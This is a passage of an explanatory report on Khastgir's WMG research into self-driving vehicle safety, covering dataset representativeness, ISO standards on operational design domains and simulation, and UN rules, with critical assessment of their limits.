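Here *s* is a category's share of the dataset and *t* is its share of real driving. The formula adds up the differences across all categories and halves the total, so a perfect match gives a distance of zero. Suppose real driving is 70% dry, 25% rainy and 5% foggy, while the dataset is 80% dry, 18% rainy and 2% foggy. The differences are 10, 7 and 3 percentage points, so the distance is 10%.

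Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the researchers estimated them by combining a prior guess with observations. They gave the guess the weight of five to 20 observations and reported a range of distances. The method counts only conditions inside the ODD. Snow in London would therefore count towards completeness but not representativeness, and a developer could not use this calculation to work out how many snowy scenes are enough.

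The researchers tried the method on 1,600 artificial scenarios in 32 categories, each combining one of two options for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They deliberately included extra bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions. The distance was between 0.1% and 0.5%, and they called the dataset highly representative.

This result looks too good. With the weights given in the paper, the dataset should differ from the researchers' prior guess about real driving by about 11%. They explain that giving the prior guess more weight moves the estimate of real driving away from the dataset, which suggests that they used the dataset's own 1,600 scenarios as their observations of the real world. If so, they were largely comparing the dataset with itself, and the example can't show that the method would catch a skewed dataset. They describe the example as deliberately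 simplified and leave comparisons on larger, more realistic datasets for later. They also acknowledge that a dataset and the estimate of real driving often come from the same source, which can hide shared biases.

Representativeness is also in tension with the idea of smart miles, because a dataset that matched real driving perfectly would contain very few of the rare dangers that testers most need. Developers can add dangerous scenarios to find faults, then adjust for how often those scenarios occur when they estimate risk. But a small distance between the dataset and real driving doesn't by itself show that a test is good.

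Even excellent data is weak evidence of how a system behaves. Two models can learn from the same data and drive differently, and a dataset full of snowy scenes doesn't show that the car slows down in snow. Poor coverage is more informative. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a dataset with no night scenes for a car intended to drive at night. Such a gap is a good reason to delay approval.

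The University of Warwick's *Safe AI* therefore overstates what OASISS can do when it says the framework can help regulators "quantifiably determine" whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Regulators can use the framework to check whether the data is adequate, but they would need tests of the system itself to judge whether it is safe enough. DriveSafeAI does include such work, since its four areas include model evaluation and the validation of simulations, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

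Wayve's involvement helps because a developer knows what data it holds and which checks are practical. But Wayve also has a commercial interest in a standard that its own products can meet. This matters most for the acceptability argument, which lets developers explain away requirements they haven't met. An independent committee advises the project, which should help, but a stronger safeguard would be for assessors with no stake in the company to apply OASISS to several developers' data and publish the results. Wayve is also a partner in the group's synthetic data project and a member of PAVE UK, a public education body that Khastgir directs, according to the University of Warwick.

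### Aircraft, ships and funding

Khastgir's group has also tried to apply the ODD to other kinds of transport. In March 2022, WMG proposed a common approach to safety assurance for land, air and sea. Working parties met from June 2022 to February 2023 to discuss safety metrics, virtual testing and how to communicate safety. Thirty-eight organisations and nearly 300 people took part. The resulting report, the University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), recommended a common framework that would use the ODD and build on existing systems in each sector.

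The idea of an ODD carries over fairly easily to other kinds of transport. A ferry's makers can specify the waves, visibility and traffic it can handle, much as a carmaker specifies roads and weather. Plans for leaving the ODD are harder to carry over, because a car can often pull over when conditions get too bad, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

The most concrete results have been in aviation. In August 2024, BSI published a vocabulary for aircraft ODDs that builds on the one for road vehicles. WMG also used STPA in a £140,000 government-funded study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis. The study found more than 50 gaps in regulations, many of which concerned how operators, air traffic controllers and landing sites would work together. The Civil Aviation Authority published the findings with recommendations for addressing the gaps.

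Progress at sea was slower. A follow-up brochure, the University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2024), reported "widespread adoption" of the ODD after meetings with Japanese and Singaporean organisations. But it also listed agreeing on the concept as one of the next steps for shipping, along with working out how the ODD fits with the "operational envelope", a related idea the industry already uses. This suggests that many in the industry had accepted the ODD in principle but had not settled how to use it.

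In November 2026 the University of Warwick credited the group with more than £15 million in research funding, over 20 projects and more than 100 international partners. The group's share of its European projects is much smaller than their total value. WMG receives £1.06 million of the €18.6 million for SYNERGIES, which is linking Europe's scenario databases and includes BMW, Renault, Stellantis and Toyota. It receives €650,000 of the more than €6 million for EVENTS, which works on vehicles facing bad weather, faulty sensors and other difficult conditions.

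## Standards, government advice and public positions

Khastgir has put much of this research into technical standards, which companies and regulators can use without working with WMG. He has led work on several for ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national bodies such as BSI.

### How ISO makes a standard

ISO first holds a vote on whether a proposed standard is needed. Most of the countries on the relevant committee must approve the proposal, and at least five must support it and nominate experts. These experts form a working group, where they give their own views rather than their countries'. They revise the text until they agree on it, and then the committee comments.

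All of ISO's member bodies can vote on the resulting draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A final draft must then pass a second vote on the same terms. A project leader can shape the wording a good deal, but can't push through a standard that many countries oppose.

ISO standards are voluntary, and national law takes precedence over them, according to ISO's guidance on how its standards may refer to the law (ISO, 2019). A standard gains force when a city writes it into a contract or a regulator accepts it as a way of producing evidence. HVM Catapult's *Foundational ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* describes one WMG-led standard as relevant to every self-driving vehicle made anywhere in the world, which could be misread as meaning that manufacturers must follow it.

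### ISO 22737: slow vehicles on set routes

Khastgir was project leader for ISO 22737, which covers low-speed Level 4 vehicles such as pods and shuttles. The University of Warwick's *First International safety standard for fully automated driving systems has been published* lists 11 countries whose experts took part, including China, Japan and the United States.

ISO (2021) limits these vehicles to 32 km/h (about 20 mph) and to routes fixed before the trip begins. Each vehicle must be able to follow its route, detect an imminent collision, and brake or steer to avoid it or reduce the harm. It must also warn other road users of the danger, report its own faults to a dispatcher, and carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as coming to a safe stop when it can't continue.

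The manufacturer has to define an ODD covering at least nine things, including speed, lighting, weather, road conditions, connectivity and whether pedestrians or cyclists may be present. The dispatcher or the vehicle can then set tighter limits for the day, such as a lower top speed in rain.

The standard also specifies when a vehicle may start and when it must stop. The vehicle must wait at a standstill until conditions are within its ODD, the dispatcher has engaged the system and the data recorder is running. It must stop driving normally if it meets a danger it can't handle, develops a serious fault, loses a communication link it needs for safety, or is about to leave its ODD. Once stopped, it needs the dispatcher's confirmation before it can go back to waiting for a trip. A shuttle caught in unexpected snow should therefore stop and stay stopped until a person has considered the situation.

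The test procedures put a pedestrian and then a cyclist in the vehicle's path, and present a hazard as it turns a corner. Other tests check that the vehicle ignores false alarms, copes when something blocks its path, and performs the minimal risk manoeuvre correctly. Testers control details such as the pedestrian's speed, starting distance and angle of approach, so different laboratories can repeat the same test.

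Repeatable tests help a buyer compare two shuttles, but a developer who knows them in advance can tune a vehicle to pass. There are also far fewer tests than scenarios in Khastgir's own shuttle analysis. ISO presents its requirements as a minimum. Passing the tests is not enough to meet the whole standard, because ISO also tells developers to carry out a hazard analysis and to follow ISO 26262 and the separate standard on the safety of the intended function.

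Aurrigo, a Coventry company that makes such vehicles, joined the British working group at WMG's invitation. Its chief technology officer, Simon Brewerton, who co-wrote the shuttle analysis with Khastgir, said it had been hard to explain how much safety engineering went into the vehicles or to compare them with others. Aurrigo and WMG had also run a government-funded project that supplied research for the standard. Aurrigo had a commercial interest in the standard, as Wayve did in OASISS, but the drafting group included experts from ten other countries, which gave some protection against that interest shaping the text.

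### ISO 34503: describing an operational design domain

Khastgir was technical author of ISO 34503 and the British document that preceded it, PAS 1883. BSI published PAS 1883 in 2020 with sponsorship from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a government unit. According to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), the first edition informed the international standard, and the new edition is a guide to using it.

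One reason for the work was that manufacturers were describing ODDs in very different ways. Two companies might both promise "city streets in good weather" but disagree about whether that included drizzle, roundabouts or roadworks. In the standard, ISO (2023) divides operating conditions into scenery (things that stay in place), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each category has subcategories. For example, scenery includes junctions, which include roundabouts.

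A developer can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another, and has to set objective boundaries. The shuttle between the railway station and the business park might have an ODD like this:

| Part of the ODD | Included | Excluded | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads on the set route, roundabouts | Motorways, roadworks | None |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, rain up to 2.5 mm an hour | Snow, fog | None |
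| Dynamic elements | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, shuttle speed up to 30 km/h | Horse riders | In rain, shuttle speed up to 20 km/h |

The conditional entry makes the top speed depend on the weather. Because the description uses numbers, an engineer can test it with one scenario at 2 mm of rain an hour, another at exactly 2.5 mm, and a third at 4 mm to see whether the shuttle detects that it has left its ODD. The standard calls for tests both inside and outside the ODD, and for comparing the full set of scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the tests cover.

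The table has no entry for a loose dog. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) explains that whether the dog is inside the ODD depends on how the developer treats unlisted conditions. Under what the paper calls a restrictive definition, the ODD contains only what the developer lists, so the dog is outside it. Under a permissive definition, the ODD contains everything the developer doesn't exclude. The restrictive reading is safer in theory because it doesn't assume the shuttle can handle conditions nobody has considered, but the dog may still run into the road.

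ISO 34503 does not cover how to test individual conditions or how a vehicle should monitor them. A developer can use it to state a limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour, but the shuttle still needs some way to measure the rain. In an article for Zenzic, an organisation that coordinates British test sites for self-driving vehicles, Khastgir wrote that working on the two documents had taught him that measuring ODD conditions needed more research.

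### OpenODD: a version for computers

ISO 34503 is for people to read, but Khastgir also led the concept project for OpenODD, a format that lets software read and compare ODDs. ASAM, a German association that develops car industry standards, published the concept in early 2022. In the University of Warwick's example, a city describes its centre in the format, and manufacturers check by computer whether their vehicles can operate there. They can also use the description to choose test scenarios.

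Khastgir then submitted the proposal for a full standard, according to ASAM, and work began in August 2022. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 with 21 organisations as authors, including Bosch, Volkswagen, WMG and Britain's Met Office. Users can write an ODD in one format, such as a spreadsheet, and translate it into another that a simulator can use.

There is some sign that OpenODD is being used beyond research. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, described how the group was implementing it at MOIA America. Because Volkswagen helped to write the standard, this is better evidence that OpenODD is practical than that the wider industry has accepted it.

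### ISO/PAS 34506: judging the simulator

Khastgir and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, co-led ISO/PAS 34506, a standard for judging whether a simulator is good enough to supply safety evidence. Work began in June 2024, according to *ISO/CD PAS 34506*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. ISO published the document on 7 October 2026, and WMG announced it on 4 November. It is a Publicly Available Specification rather than a full International Standard.

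Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels at which assessors qualify a simulator: how it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A simulator that reproduces dry roads well could still give misleading results if an engineer used it to test braking on ice.

The scheme covers both open-loop and closed-loop simulation. In an open-loop test, the driving software responds to a fixed sequence of inputs, such as a recording. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions affect what happens next, so if it brakes late, the simulated car gets closer to a cyclist ahead. Closed-loop tests can show whether a mistake leads to a crash, but small simulator errors can build up during the test.

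ISO (2026) does not cover the validation of individual models, such as a model of a camera or of a car's handling, so those need to be validated by other methods. It also does not cover the evaluation of the ADS itself, so qualifying a simulator does not show that any vehicle is safe.

Transport Canada funded the underlying research. Wayve, which contributed to the document, welcomed it but said it wanted the standard to develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. Manufacturers may be able to use the scheme to support applications under the UN's new regulation on automated driving, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible. The scheme does not replace the regulation's requirements.

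### Advising governments

The University of Warwick's *Safe Autonomy* describes Khastgir as an adviser to the Department for Transport and a British representative at ISO and at UNECE, the UN commission where governments agree vehicle regulations. His advisory posts include the department's Science Advisory Council and CCAV's expert panel on the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for self-driving vehicles on British roads.

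Khastgir can influence decisions through these posts, but he does not make them. Parliament passes the laws, the Vehicle Certification Agency approves vehicles for sale, and governments adopt UN rules. When he presented the OASISS framework for judging driving data to UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, he was offering a proposal that regulators were free to ignore.

His largest claim to influence is over the global rules for fully automated vehicles that the UN adopted on 24 June 2026. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, monitor vehicles in use and record data.

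In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, Khastgir (2026) said "we" had worked on the regulation with governments, companies and others for eight years, and that research at WMG was part of the evidence behind it. This is his own account, and he doesn't identify which provisions came from WMG's research. His long involvement in UN and ISO work makes some influence likely, but hundreds of people shape a global regulation, so one group's share would be hard to isolate.

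Khastgir also directs PAVE UK, a public education body whose members include his research partner Wayve. On 3 September 2026 the university announced that he had welcomed news from Wayve and Uber about autonomous rides. His support for a partner's service carries less weight than an independent assessment, though industry ties are common among experts in this field and these are public.

### What he argues about safety

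In his Zenzic article, Khastgir called "absolute safety", meaning no possibility of injury from any cause, a myth. He reasoned that a vehicle may meet an unlimited number of situations in its lifetime, so nobody can show that it will handle them all. Developers can more realistically say what a vehicle can and can't do. He compared a pod on a set urban route, which must cope with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that works only on a divided four-lane road in the dry. Each could be safe in its own conditions but dangerous in the other's.

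Khastgir concluded that safe deployment requires both a safe product and people who use it safely. Informed safety addresses the second requirement, and the phrase now appears in the introduction to ISO 34503. Its inclusion shows that the committee accepted the idea, although the simulator study behind it did not establish whether telling people a system's limits makes their trust more accurate.

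The argument against absolute safety is sound, but it doesn't settle the harder question of how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can learn from a precise ODD where a shuttle will operate, but not whether one serious injury in ten million trips would be tolerable, or who should decide. The UN rules require that systems pose no unreasonable risk, which still leaves room for judgement.

Khastgir also favours checking safety repeatedly, which makes sense for vehicles whose software keeps changing. Britain's regulations on permits for automated passenger services, such as robotaxis, came into force on 15 May 2026. In *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, Khastgir (2026) praised the regulations for reassessing operators periodically and for starting with shorter permits that can lengthen as confidence grows. He also welcomed the powers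 to vary, suspend or withdraw a permit on safety grounds.

Khastgir was not entirely satisfied with the regulations. They provide for operators to share information with the emergency services and the government, but he warned that without a standard content and format, the evidence would be inconsistent between operators. For example, if one company counts every sudden stop as an incident and another counts only collisions, the company that reports more will look more dangerous.

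### Objections to limits, scenarios and safety cases

Some of the criticism concerns the concept of an ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) says the terms have been ambiguous and treats them mathematically, but it leaves the treatment of time to later work. Suppose the shuttle's rain limit is 2.5 mm an hour and a ten-second burst exceeds it. The shuttle may stop often and in awkward places if it must stop at once, but if it can wait, somebody has to decide for how long.

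ISO 34503 reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. It defines the ODD as a specification of the vehicle and the target operational domain as a description of the place where vehicles will work. But its example of a city council writing an "ODD" when buying a transport service sounds more like a description of the place. According to one passage, the target domain will often be wider than the ODD, but according to another, the ODD should in general be wider. A vehicle that fits the first passage can't handle all the conditions in the place where it will work, while one that fits the second can, so a reader could easily misunderstand what a developer has promised.

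ODDs may also leave out people who help the vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), on vehicles with remote operators, compares the ODD with the "operational envelope" for ships, which also includes the human crew's abilities and the available fallbacks. A remote operator might guide a shuttle safely around roadworks over a good connection, but not over a slow one. ISO 22737 partly addresses this concern, since it defines the dispatcher's role and includes connectivity in the ODD. ISO 34503 also has an optional annex on conditions inside the vehicle.

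A more basic objection is that developers can't list every situation that matters, which limits both ODDs and test scenarios. Khastgir agrees that they can't, and rejects absolute safety for that reason. ISO 34503 is also written on the assumption that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may encounter, and it provides for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. This works only if the vehicle detects in time that it is leaving. A car that enters thick fog at motorway speed may have no safe place to stop, and one that fails to recognise an unfamiliar hazard won't start the manoeuvre.

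The UN rules include the safety case, a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Khastgir calls this inclusion a key feature and a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. A safety case suits a technology that no fixed list of tests can cover, but it relies on the company seeking approval to argue for its own system. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method that Khastgir uses, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and may overlook contrary evidence.

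Audits and monitoring under the UN rules should help, as should Khastgir's proposed common data format, which would make operators easier to compare. But a common format can't reveal an incident that an operator never recorded, so regulators will also need the staff and access to investigate for themselves.
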